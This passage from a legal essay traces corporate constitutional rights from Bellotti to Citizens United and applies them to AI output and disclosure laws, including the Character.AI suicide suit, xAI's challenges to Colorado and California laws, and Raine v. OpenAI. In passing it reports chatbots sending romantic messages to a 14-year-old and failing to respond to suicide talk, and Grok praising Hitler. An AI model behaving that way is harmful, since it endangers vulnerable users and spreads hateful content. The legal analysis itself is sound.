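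Massachusetts therefore needed a compelling justification. It argued that rich companies would drown out other voices, but Powell found no evidence that corporate spending had been overwhelming, or even significant, in the state's referendums. It also argued that shareholders might disagree with the company's message. But the law would have stopped a company from speaking even if every shareholder approved, and it left managers free to spend shareholders' money on many other causes.

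*Inside the Bellotti Court* argues that shifting the emphasis from the speaker to the speech made it easier for Powell to get five votes, and he got exactly five. A justice who doubted that banks have rights could still agree that voters may hear from them. The same reasoning could help someone defending AI output, because Powell's test does not require the judge to decide what kind of thing the speaker is.

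Justice William Rehnquist's dissent in *Bellotti* set out the main alternative. He asked which rights are incidental to a corporation's existence, a test he took from Chief Justice John Marshall's opinion in *Dartmouth College*. A company that may own property needs due process to protect it. A newspaper company needs freedom of the press, and perhaps a business needs some freedom to advertise. But a bank can do all its chartered business without campaigning on income tax. Rehnquist added that states give companies potentially perpetual life and limited liability (shareholders are not personally responsible for the company's debts) to make them efficient, and could reasonably fear the same advantages in politics. Congress and 30 other states had also restricted corporate political activity.

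He also thought it quite likely that Massachusetts had silenced the companies simply to win the vote, but he would still have upheld the law. He answered Powell's point about listeners by saying that voters lost nothing, because every human being connected with the companies remained free to speak.

Powell's best reply was that a state's power to create corporations cannot include unlimited power to define their rights, because the state could then deny them due process as well. But Rehnquist had not claimed that states have unlimited power. His test would give each entity the rights that its function requires. This is workable for a bank with a narrow purpose but harder to apply to modern corporations, whose charters usually allow any lawful business.

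### The choice not to speak

Reasoning based on listeners' rights explains the next step less well. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, mailed its newsletter with customers' bills. State regulators decided that the spare space in the envelopes belonged to the customers, and ordered the company to let a consumer group that often opposed it use that space four times a year.

The Court struck down the order in *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), without a majority opinion. Powell wrote for four justices that the order burdened the company's speech, because the company might avoid controversial subjects rather than invite a reply, and that it forced the company to carry views it disagreed with. Powell had been the chief advocate of the public's interest in hearing from many sources, and the order would have given customers information from an additional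 source. To rule for the company, he had to treat it as a speaker entitled to choose what to say.

Rehnquist objected that the right not to speak protects freedom of conscience, and that to attribute a mind to a corporation for that purpose is "to confuse metaphor with reality". His argument is the stronger one if conscience is the only basis for the right. But Powell's concern about companies avoiding controversy does not depend on whether a utility has a conscience. The decision has become important to companies that challenge disclosure laws.

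### Election spending

*Bellotti* concerned ballot questions, and Powell expressly left open the rules for candidate elections, where spending might corrupt the winner. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on corporate spending in candidate elections in *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), but overruled that decision in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010).

Citizens United was a nonprofit corporation with a budget of about $12 million, most of it from individual donors and a little from businesses. It had made a 90-minute film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, and a cable company proposed to offer the film on demand for $1.2 million. Federal law made it a crime for corporations and unions to pay for such broadcasts from their general funds shortly before an election. They could pay through a political action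 committee, a separate fund with its own reporting rules, but fewer than 2,000 of the country's millions of corporations had one.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the government may not suppress political speech because the speaker is a corporation. He used both older arguments. He reasoned from members' rights that Congress cannot punish "associations of citizens" for speaking, and he added that it cannot deprive the public of the right to decide which speakers deserve attention. The Court upheld the law's disclosure requirements, and SCOTUSblog's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* notes that corporations still could not give money directly to campaigns.

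Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in a concurrence that the First Amendment's text "offers no foothold for excluding any category of speaker", a line that MTSU's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* quotes. The wording alone could cover almost anything that produces speech, but his examples were individuals, partnerships of individuals, and incorporated or unincorporated associations of individuals, so he was probably thinking only of people and groups of people.

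Justice John Paul Stevens had joined the majority in *Bellotti*, but he wrote the main dissent in *Citizens United* and argued that his colleagues had read the earlier case far too broadly. He pointed out that American law already treats speakers differently when they are students, prisoners, soldiers, foreigners or government employees. If a speaker's identity never mattered, he argued, enemy propaganda broadcasts in wartime would deserve the same protection as speech by Allied commanders. Kennedy answered that the exceptions exist to let institutions such as schools, prisons and the armed forces do their work. He left open whether Congress could restrict foreign speakers.

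Stevens also asked who is speaking when a company runs a political advertisement. Customers and employees have no say, most shareholders know nothing about it, and the directors generally may not spend company money on their private convictions. He wrote that corporations have "no consciences, no beliefs, no feelings, no thoughts, no desires". In his view, restricting their spending therefore does not stop any human being from speaking.

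Stevens's reply to the listeners'-rights argument is more useful for later cases because it accepts the premise. If courts protect speech for the audience's benefit, they should check whether the audience does benefit. People have limited time, and a company that buys the best broadcasting slots before an election may leave voters hearing fewer views. Whether this happens depends on facts about audiences, but the majority mostly treated it as a matter of principle. Under Stevens's approach, a legislature could defend a restriction with evidence that a particular source of speech leaves listeners worse informed.

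### Religious exercise through a statute

Corporations also gained a right from Congress. The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 forbids the federal government from substantially burdening "a person's exercise of religion" unless it has a compelling reason and uses the least restrictive means. Another statute provides that "person" in federal laws normally includes corporations.

In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby Stores* (2014), three family-owned companies objected to federal rules that required their employee health plans to cover contraception. The largest, the craft chain Hobby Lobby, had about 13,000 employees. The owners believed that four of the twenty required methods could end a human life after conception. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a five-justice majority, held that the Religious Freedom Restoration Act protects closely held companies, meaning those with few owners. He reasoned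 that the law gives rights to corporations in order to protect the people associated with them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered in dissent that the employees were also associated with the company and did not necessarily share the owners' faith. She also pointed out that incorporation separates the owners from the company's obligations, and asked why it should not separate the company from the owners' religion too. Chief Justice Roger Taney had made a similar objection in 1839 to basing a corporation's rights on those of its members.

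*Hobby Lobby* interprets a statute, so Congress could reverse it by amending that statute. That makes it a weaker precedent than *Citizens United* for an entity seeking constitutional protection. But it shows how a general definition of "person", written for convenience, can give corporations a right that legislators may not have had in mind.

Lawyers can also leave the corporation out of the legal question. In *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018), a bakery company challenged a Colorado order issued after it refused to make a wedding cake for a same-sex couple. Lee (2020), in *Conscience of Corporations*, observes that the question the company's lawyers put to the Supreme Court didn't mention the company, only the beliefs of its owner, Jack Phillips.

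### The rights corporations were refused

Corporations were first refused the privileges and immunities that Article IV gives to citizens. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), Virginia had fined Samuel Paul for selling fire insurance for New York companies that had not made the deposit the state required. Justice Stephen Field, who later did much to make railroads "persons", wrote that the clause covers only natural persons who owe allegiance to a state. He added that a corporation's powers are special grants from its home state, which other states should be able to refuse to recognise. *Western Turf* extended the refusal to the similar clause in the Fourteenth Amendment, which ties citizenship to birth or naturalisation.

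Corporations were refused the Fifth Amendment right not to be compelled to be a witness against oneself in a criminal case, and this refusal has affected regulation more than any other. In *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), a grand jury investigating the tobacco trade demanded company papers from Edwin Hale, an officer of a firm that supplied the trade. The justices held that he could not withhold them on the company's behalf. They reasoned that a state charters a corporation on certain conditions and must be able to check whether the corporation has kept to them.

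*Braswell v. United States* (1988) applied this rule to very small businesses. Randy Braswell owned and ran two companies, and argued that handing over their records would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled five to four that he had to produce them, but that prosecutors could not tell a jury the records came from him. The dissenters thought this was an unconvincing fiction, since anyone could guess where the records came from. But an owner who could refuse would get the benefits of a corporation without the inspection that comes with it.

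The majority in *Hale* also held that the Fourth Amendment, which protects "the people" from unreasonable searches and seizures, covers corporations. Harlan disagreed because he did not think a corporation could be one of "the people". The majority found the demand for Hale's papers far too broad, but Hale still lost because he had refused to answer any questions. Corporations have kept their Fourth Amendment protection, but it is weaker than a human being's. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), for example, the justices held that federal workplace inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry, but made the warrant easier to get than one for a criminal search.

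These rulings leave the government with considerable access to information held by AI companies. An incorporated developer cannot refuse a subpoena for its safety tests on the ground that they would incriminate it. But it can object that the demand is unreasonably broad, and can often insist on a warrant before an inspector enters its premises.

In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the Supreme Court held that corporations have no "personal privacy" under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets agencies withhold law-enforcement files whose release would invade such privacy. AT&T had told the Federal Communications Commission that it might have overcharged the government under a programme for schools, and a trade association representing some of its competitors asked for the records. AT&T argued that because the statute defines "person" to include corporations, "personal" must include them too. All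 eight justices who took part rejected this. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that an adjective need not follow the meaning of the related noun, and that people use "personal" to mean the opposite of business-related.

Corporations have never had a constitutional right to vote in public elections either. The amendments on voting protect "citizens of the United States", so the reasoning in *Paul* would probably defeat any claim. Stevens argued in *Citizens United* that because voting is also a way of expressing a political view, the fact that corporations can't vote shows that a speaker's identity must matter. A legislature can still give companies votes in special cases. In 1973 the Court upheld a California water district's rule that only landowners, some of which were corporations, could vote, with votes weighted by the value of their land.

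Powell tried to give a general test in a footnote to *Bellotti*. He wrote that some guarantees are "purely personal", and that whether a corporation can claim a guarantee depends on the provision's "nature, history, and purpose". This test fits the results but would not have predicted all of them. The First and Fifth Amendments both protect a right to stay silent, yet a company can refuse to carry another group's newsletter under the First but cannot withhold evidence of its own crimes under the Fifth.

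### Three rationales

Most of the rights corporations won rest on one of three arguments. Judges often combine them, so the table shows only the main argument for each right. The last column matters most for a company without human members, which would have trouble using the first argument.

| Rationale | Rights that mainly rest on it | What the claimant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Members' rights | Access to federal courts (*Deveaux*); privacy of membership lists (the NAACP in Alabama); religious exercise by statute (*Hobby Lobby*); part of *Citizens United* | People behind the entity who hold the right themselves |
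| Listeners' rights | Advertising (*Virginia Pharmacy*); political speech (*Bellotti* and part of *Citizens United*) | A willing speaker and an audience with an interest in the speech |
| The entity itself | Property and contracts; protection from unreasonable searches (*Hale*); refusal to carry another's message (*Pacific Gas and Electric*) | A right that suits that kind of entity |

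## Whether AI output and model design are protected speech

In January 2025 the makers of a chatbot app asked a federal judge in Orlando, Florida, to dismiss a lawsuit over a boy's death, arguing in part that the chatbot's words were protected speech. They relied mainly on their users' right to receive those words. The Supreme Court had applied the same reasoning to drug price advertising and corporate campaigning. The companies did not claim that the chatbot had rights of its own.

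### The Florida case

Sewell Setzer III was 14 and had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app where people create and talk to chatbot characters. Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, reports that he mainly used characters resembling those in *Game of Thrones*. According to Tech Justice Law, a group that represents his parents, the app sent him romantic messages and had no working safeguard when he brought up suicide. He killed himself immediately after a character told him to come home to her. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and deceptive trade practices.

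The company argued that the First Amendment protects listeners whatever the source of the speech, and quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark in *Citizens United* that the amendment refers to "speech", not speakers. It also cited earlier cases in which judges dismissed similar claims against media companies. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* adds that the company compared its chatbots to computer-controlled characters in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection.

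Garcia's lawyers replied that words are speech only if someone intends to communicate something with them, and that a language model has no intentions. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, supported them with an analogy to copyright, arguing that a work without a human author gets no copyright and so should get no free-speech protection either. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because copyright exists to reward authors, while free speech also serves audiences. A newspaper has the right to print a plain fact, for example, even though nobody can copyright it. The clinic also argued that the judge could not decide the issue without evidence, and her eventual ruling was closer to this argument.

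### The talking cat

Garcia also had an odd precedent. In the early 1980s a couple in Augusta, Georgia, asked passers-by for contributions to hear their cat, Blackie, make sounds like human speech. The police insisted that the couple buy a business licence. The couple paid and then sued, claiming the licensing ordinance violated their freedom of speech and association.

In *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), the federal appeals court for Georgia, Florida and Alabama upheld the ordinance as an ordinary tax on occupations. The judges refused in a footnote to hear a claim about the cat's own speech. They wrote that Blackie "cannot be considered a 'person'" and so was not protected by the Bill of Rights. They also saw no need for his owners to assert his rights for him, since he could clearly speak for himself.

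That court's holdings bind federal trial judges in Florida, so Garcia's lawyers called *Miles* "a large obstacle" for Character Technologies. The company answered that *Miles* did not control Garcia's case, because the passage about the cat was three sentences in a humorous footnote that never mentioned listeners' rights. The company was probably right, since it was claiming that human beings had a right to read, and the court had denied only that a cat had a right to speak. *Miles* would be a more direct obstacle to a suit in an AI system's own name, though even then a lawyer could argue that the remark was unnecessary to the result and therefore not binding.

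### "Not prepared" to call it speech

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all of the case proceed. On the free-speech defence, she held that the company may assert its users' First Amendment rights. Litigants normally have to rely on their own rights, so this was a gain for the company, and other chatbot makers can cite it. But the users' right to receive speech applies only if the chatbot's output is speech, and Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage.

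Courthouse News quotes her explanation. The defendants had named several protected media that chatbots resemble, but had not explained what the resemblance consisted of, or "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI system that generates text.)

AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision unfortunate. The free-speech organisation FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objected that the order began by presuming that the text was not expressive and ignored some of the people whose rights were involved. For example, Character.AI users who write a character's personality have some claim to be its authors.

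Much of this disagreement is about whether the company has to show that chatbot text is expressive. Judges ask a person who burns a flag to show that the act expresses something, but they don't ask that of a person who prints a sentence. If chatbot text is simply words, Conway demanded an explanation that the company didn't have to give, but her demand was reasonable if the text is the product of a mechanical process and only happens to look like language.

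Conway also allowed some claims to avoid the speech issue. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the app could count as a product where a claim arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". That clearly covers a claim that the app failed to check users' ages, but not a claim that a character said something terrible.

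The company could not appeal automatically, because Conway had only refused to dismiss the case. It asked for permission to file an immediate appeal, and FIRE supported the request, warning that early decisions about new technologies sometimes become defaults for decades. But in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* notes. No appeals court reviewed the order, and it does not bind other judges. The settlement also spared the industry an appellate ruling on some of the least sympathetic facts a chatbot company could have.

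### Justice Barrett's question

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a U.S. Supreme Court case about social media, offers some guidance on when a computer's output expresses a human choice. Florida and Texas had restricted how large platforms remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority also wrote that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts. The majority did not decide whether this holds for algorithms that respond only to what users do online.

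Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. She thought the First Amendment protects a decision by people at a platform to remove posts that support a certain candidate, even if an algorithm they write does most of the deleting, because the algorithm only carries out their choice. She asked, but did not answer, whether a human has made an expressive choice when the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a language model decides what is hateful.

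*Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* reports that Conway found this concurrence instructive and thought Character.AI's output "appears more akin to the latter", meaning output without a human expressive choice. Barrett wrote only for herself, so the concurrence is not binding. But it suggests that a developer could do better than Character Technologies by showing the judge where people made expressive choices.

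### xAI and the design of Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, tried this in April 2026. It sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan or housing. The law required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", and each violation could cost $20,000.

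In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), xAI identifies the human judgments at each stage of making a language model. Developers choose the training data. They write or approve answers to sample questions, and write the rubrics that human raters use to reward some answers over others. They also write a system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every query. One of Grok's prompts tells it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they are well supported. A person at xAI chose that instruction to give the answers a certain character, which is close to Barrett's protected example.

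The complaint also describes a hypothetical developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets and trains a model to name Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, not Nikola Jokić, as the best basketball player. This is a good example of a developer speaking through a model, but it is unusually favourable to xAI because the developer has chosen the answer in advance. Nobody at the company expected or has read most of the answers a chatbot gives.

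xAI goes further and claims that "every choice" it makes in developing Grok is expressive. That is hard to accept as a general rule, since some choices only make a model faster or cheaper. The complaint also asserts that the details of how Grok is designed and functions are "irrelevant to this lawsuit". Under Barrett's approach they could decide it.

xAI relies on *Moody* and on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. xAI argues that Colorado would likewise force it to express the state's views, because it could comply only by changing Grok's training data, fine-tuning or internal structure. But the Cato Institute (2026) points out that in *303 Creative* the state accepted that the designer's work was expressive. For Grok, that is the main point in dispute. The designer would also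 have composed each website herself, which makes it easier to see the websites as her speech.

The complaint's second argument, based on users' rights, could reach further. It cites *Bellotti* and *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail containing foreign communist propaganda because it violated the recipients' rights. xAI concludes that speech can be protected even if no speaker with First Amendment rights produced it. If judges agree, they could protect AI output without deciding whether it expresses anyone's views or whether the system is a person. *Lamont* supports this only in part, because the foreign propagandists may have lacked First Amendment rights but were still human beings expressing views.

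xAI also objects that the law takes sides, because it exempts discrimination meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. If Grok's output is speech, this may be the law's greatest weakness, since judges very rarely uphold laws that favour one viewpoint. Colorado could answer that it is regulating who gets a loan or a job. A ban on racial discrimination in hiring can require an employer to take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only", and the Supreme Court has treated that as a side effect of regulating conduct. A model's score that leads a lender to reject an applicant looks more like part of the lender's decision than like a contribution to debate.

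### A halt without a ruling

The U.S. Justice Department moved to join xAI's side on April 24, its first intervention in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department did not take up the speech argument. Its complaint relied on equal protection, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026). It argued that the law pushed developers to discriminate to avoid unequal results, and that the diversity exemption allowed them to do so openly.

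Three days later a magistrate judge, Cyrus Chung, approved a halt to enforcement that xAI and the state had jointly requested. *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026) bars the attorney general from opening an investigation into violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned motion for a preliminary injunction. The halt also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session. For now, xAI has the main benefit of an injunction without having had to persuade a judge that it would probably win.

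Colorado's legislators then repealed the law. *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (LawFuel, 2026) dates its replacement to May 14, and the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) describes the new law as narrower. A company that uses an AI system to influence an important decision must notify the people affected. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the system's role and let them ask how to correct inaccurate data. These duties fall on companies that use AI and require little or no change to how a developer trains a model, so xAI would find it harder to argue that the new law forces it to rewrite Grok's views.

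The case now depends on the state's rules for carrying out the new law. The attorney general's office held a hearing on draft rules on October 26. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, expected the final version only shortly before January 1. xAI then has 28 days to ask for an injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint. The lawsuit has already helped delay one law and may affect how the state enforces the new one, but no judge has decided whether designing Grok is speech.

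xAI did get a ruling in Minnesota in September 2026, but not one about speech. Minnesota had banned AI tools that produce realistic nude images from pictures of real people, with penalties of $500,000 for each unlawful use. xAI said it already prohibited users from making such images without consent. According to MPR News (2026), it argued that the ban would also block satire and edited family photographs, and so violate its users' First Amendment rights. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued only days before the law took effect, nearly three months after its passage. The judge refused an injunction mainly because of that delay, found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI has appealed. The appeals court may avoid the constitutional question too, since it can uphold the refusal on the same grounds.

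### Whose speech could it be?

Scholars have gone further than the judges. In 2023 Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* that the First Amendment generally protects what language models produce. They accepted that the models themselves have no rights, and based the protection on the rights of people and companies. Developers shape the output through training, users ask for it and often turn it into speech of their own, and readers have an interest in receiving it. The usual exceptions would still apply, so a developer could be liable for defamation, for example.

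Peter Salib took the opposite position in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), arguing that when a model writes an answer, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. He reasoned that a developer who builds something that can produce almost any statement, including contradictory ones, has not asserted any of them, and that a user who asks a question has not expressed the answer. Readers may value what they learn from the output, but people also learn from many things that are not speech. Salib was especially concerned that safety laws might fail if judges applied strict scrutiny whenever a state tried to stop a model from giving dangerous information.

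Salib's account of developers was more convincing when they had little control over what their models wrote. As xAI's complaint shows, developers now adjust models deliberately, down to the tone in which a model discusses politics. As that control improves, the claim that output reflects the developer's choices gets stronger. But the claim remains weak for unintended behaviour, which is often what regulators worry about most. A law aimed only at unintended behaviour would interfere with very little that the developer had chosen to express.

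The argument based on readers' interests is the most durable part of the case for protection because it does not depend on the developer's control over the output. But under Justice John Paul Stevens's reasoning in *Citizens United*, a state could defend a restriction by showing that the output harms its audience. That defense would probably be stronger for a restriction protecting a 14-year-old who is talking to a chatbot about suicide than for one protecting a voter deciding on a tax.

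### Claiming the words and disclaiming them

Companies that call AI output speech also try to avoid responsibility for it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company over his suicide. In its formal answer of November 2025, OpenAI claimed that the lawsuit would restrain speech protected by the First Amendment. Schneier (2026) points out in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* that OpenAI also said in the answer that it offers ChatGPT "as is", without promising accuracy, and that the boy had got around its safeguards. Raising the First Amendment defence in the answer preserved it for later in the case, but an answer sets out only one side's position.

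Schneier, a security expert writing in November 2026, argues that companies call AI output human speech when they want to claim rights and the machine's own doing when they want to avoid blame. Google has long told American courts that its search results are its own opinion, but when a Minnesota company sued over an AI-written summary, Google answered that the system had merely summarised the web. After Grok praised Hitler in 2025, xAI blamed a code update that it said was independent of the model. Air Canada told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. Schneier proposes treating words that no person chose as a product and making the company that built the model responsible for them.

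This is hard to dispute as a description of the companies' lawyers, but it does not show that the speech claims are wrong. Defendants commonly plead inconsistent arguments, and the rules allow it. Protected speakers can also be liable for what they say. A newspaper has full First Amendment rights and still pays damages if it knowingly prints damaging lies about someone. But a company cannot consistently claim both that an answer expresses its editorial judgment and that it had nothing to do with the answer.

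A federal statute known as Section 230 generally shields websites from liability for information that other people provide. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia heard a case about the death of a 10-year-old girl who had seen videos of a choking "challenge" that TikTok recommended to her. The judges reasoned that if *Moody* makes a platform's recommendations its own expression, Section 230 does not cover them. A developer that successfully claims a model's answers as its own speech may lose similar protection, which gives some developers a reason to prefer arguments based on their users' rights.

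### A law that orders retraining

An imaginary state law about dangerous biology shows how much depends on the category. If a model gives working instructions for making certain viruses more contagious, the law requires its developer to retrain it until it stops. The developer would collect many requests for such instructions, pair each with a refusal, train the model on the pairs and test it again. Some of the information is in published journals, and a human author could lawfully print it. The developer sues, complaining that the retrained model also refuses legitimate questions about vaccines.

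**If the judge treats the law as a product rule**, the developer will almost certainly lose, because rational basis review applies and preventing epidemics is a legitimate aim. But Conway's version of the product theory covered defects in an app and excluded the ideas in it, and here the supposed defect is the information itself. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide, and the Ninth Circuit refused to apply product liability to the ideas in a book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like a technical tool. The state would compare step-by-step laboratory instructions to the charts, and the developer would compare them to the mushroom guide.

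**If the judge sees a rule about conduct** that affects speech only incidentally, intermediate scrutiny applies, and the state's aim must be unrelated to suppressing expression. This approach suits output that does something when it runs. In 2001, a federal appeals court agreed that software for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the code did. A law against AI agents breaking into computers would be even easier to defend, because a break-in is not speech. The virus law is harder to describe as a rule about conduct, since the instructions do nothing until a person reads and understands them. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court required a stronger justification from the government when communicating a message triggered the law.

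**If the judge treats the law as a restriction on speech**, it is content-based and has to survive strict scrutiny. The state's aim is clearly compelling, so the dispute would be over whether it had a less restrictive way to achieve it. xAI's complaint describes one, a filter that scans answers before the user sees them and blocks instructions for weapons. The developer would argue that a filter stops the dangerous answers without changing the model. The state would reply that a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filter, while retraining changes the model itself. The state would need technical evidence for that reply, because people can sometimes undo this kind of training too. The state could still win, as the government did in *Holder*, even though the law in that case barred people from giving even peaceful advice to terrorist groups.

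Putting AI output outside the First Amendment altogether because of these results would let the same state pass a second law ordering developers to retrain any model that criticises the governor.

| How the judge classifies the law | Order to remove virus instructions | Order to remove criticism of the governor |
|---|---|---|
| Product safety | Almost certainly upheld | Might be upheld, if the state says it is preventing errors |
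| Conduct with an incidental effect on speech | Probably upheld, if this category fits | Struck down, because the aim is to suppress expression |
| Content-based restriction on speech | Uncertain, and dependent on evidence about filters and other alternatives | Struck down |

The second law is the best argument for some constitutional protection, because it harms the voters who would have read the model's answers, whether or not those answers express anyone's views. The virus law is the best argument against protecting every answer equally. A judge could strike down the second law and uphold the virus law by treating AI output as speech that a state with good evidence can sometimes restrict. The developer in the virus case would then have a real chance to delay the order while the parties disputed the evidence, and the model might keep giving the instructions during the delay.

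## Disclosure and audit laws against compelled-speech and trade-secret claims

Colorado's law might have forced xAI to change Grok, but a California law that xAI had challenged a few months earlier required only that the company describe Grok's training data. A developer that defeats such a law can keep the public, and sometimes regulators, from learning what went into a model or how dangerous it may be. The developer can object that the state is compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets, or searching its business without proper authority.

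### Twelve questions about training data

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers that offer a generative AI system to Californians, even for free, must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, whether any of it is copyrighted or personal, and how the developer cleaned it. The requirement applies to models released since January 2022.

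The statute does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and it sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) identifies the state's general Unfair Competition Law as the likely means of enforcement. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes both summaries as general, especially OpenAI's. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, and posted a short summary the next day. The company said that this summary revealed no trade secrets but that the law required more.

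xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) makes three claims. The company argues that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak, and is too vague to follow. It says that developers compete by finding good data their rivals are not using, so a public list of sources would give those rivals a "roadmap". Consumers, in its view, care how a model performs and would gain little from technical details about its training.

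### When a state can make a company speak

The most lenient test for compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but he did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. The Court had protected advertising nine years earlier because it informs consumers, so it reasoned that advertisers have little constitutional interest in withholding facts from them.

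Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain how judges now choose among three tests. Simplified, the steps are:

1. Decide whether the required statement is commercial speech, such as information that helps people choose a product. If it is not, strict scrutiny normally applies and the law will probably fail.
2. If it is commercial, ask whether it is "purely factual and uncontroversial". If so, *Zauderer* applies, and the law stands if it is reasonably related to a substantial state interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.
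3. Otherwise apply *Central Hudson* (1980), a form of intermediate scrutiny. The state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

Judges disagree about every step. Some would confine *Zauderer* to its original purpose of correcting misleading advertisements, which would send most disclosure laws to the third step.

The Supreme Court narrowed the second step in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which oppose abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The justices refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and partly because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". They said they were not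 questioning traditional health warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products. Lower courts have nevertheless used *NIFLA* against some product warnings. Sokhansanj and Arnold point to rulings against cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate, where the controversy was scientific.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, narrowed the first step in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). California had required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, racism and misinformation. The court decided that these reports were not commercial speech and blocked the requirement under strict scrutiny. It suggested that the state could still make a platform publish its terms of service and existing moderation policies. On this view, a company may have to disclose a policy it already has, but the state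 cannot easily make it use the state's categories to take a position on a disputed subject.

The Ninth Circuit ruled more favorably for regulators in *PhRMA v. Stolfi* (2025). By two votes to one, it upheld an Oregon law that requires drug companies to report the reasons for certain price increases. The court treated information about a specific product as commercial even though the companies were not advertising anything.

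### Judge Bernal's order

Jesus Bernal, a federal trial judge in California, refused xAI a preliminary injunction against AB 2013 on March 4, 2026. He held that xAI could sue because it did not want to disclose any more and the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he then used *Stolfi* to classify the law. It makes developers speak directly to the public, which would normally bring strict scrutiny, but he thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI models.

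xAI had argued that California's real aim was to root out bias in training data and so influence what models say. Bernal found that the language about bias came from a labour federation that supported the bill. Nothing in the statute itself asked about bias or regulated a model's output.

The judge was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But evidence might later show that they were of limited use, or that the law required more than necessary. He concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" but not the likelihood that an injunction requires.

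The phrase is more useful as a guide to the evidence California may need than as a prediction. California could probably have won under *Zauderer* on the text of the law, but under *Central Hudson* it may have to prove that people use the summaries and that a shorter list would not be enough. That demand is fair in principle, but a state defending a new disclosure law will seldom have such evidence, because nobody has read the disclosures yet.

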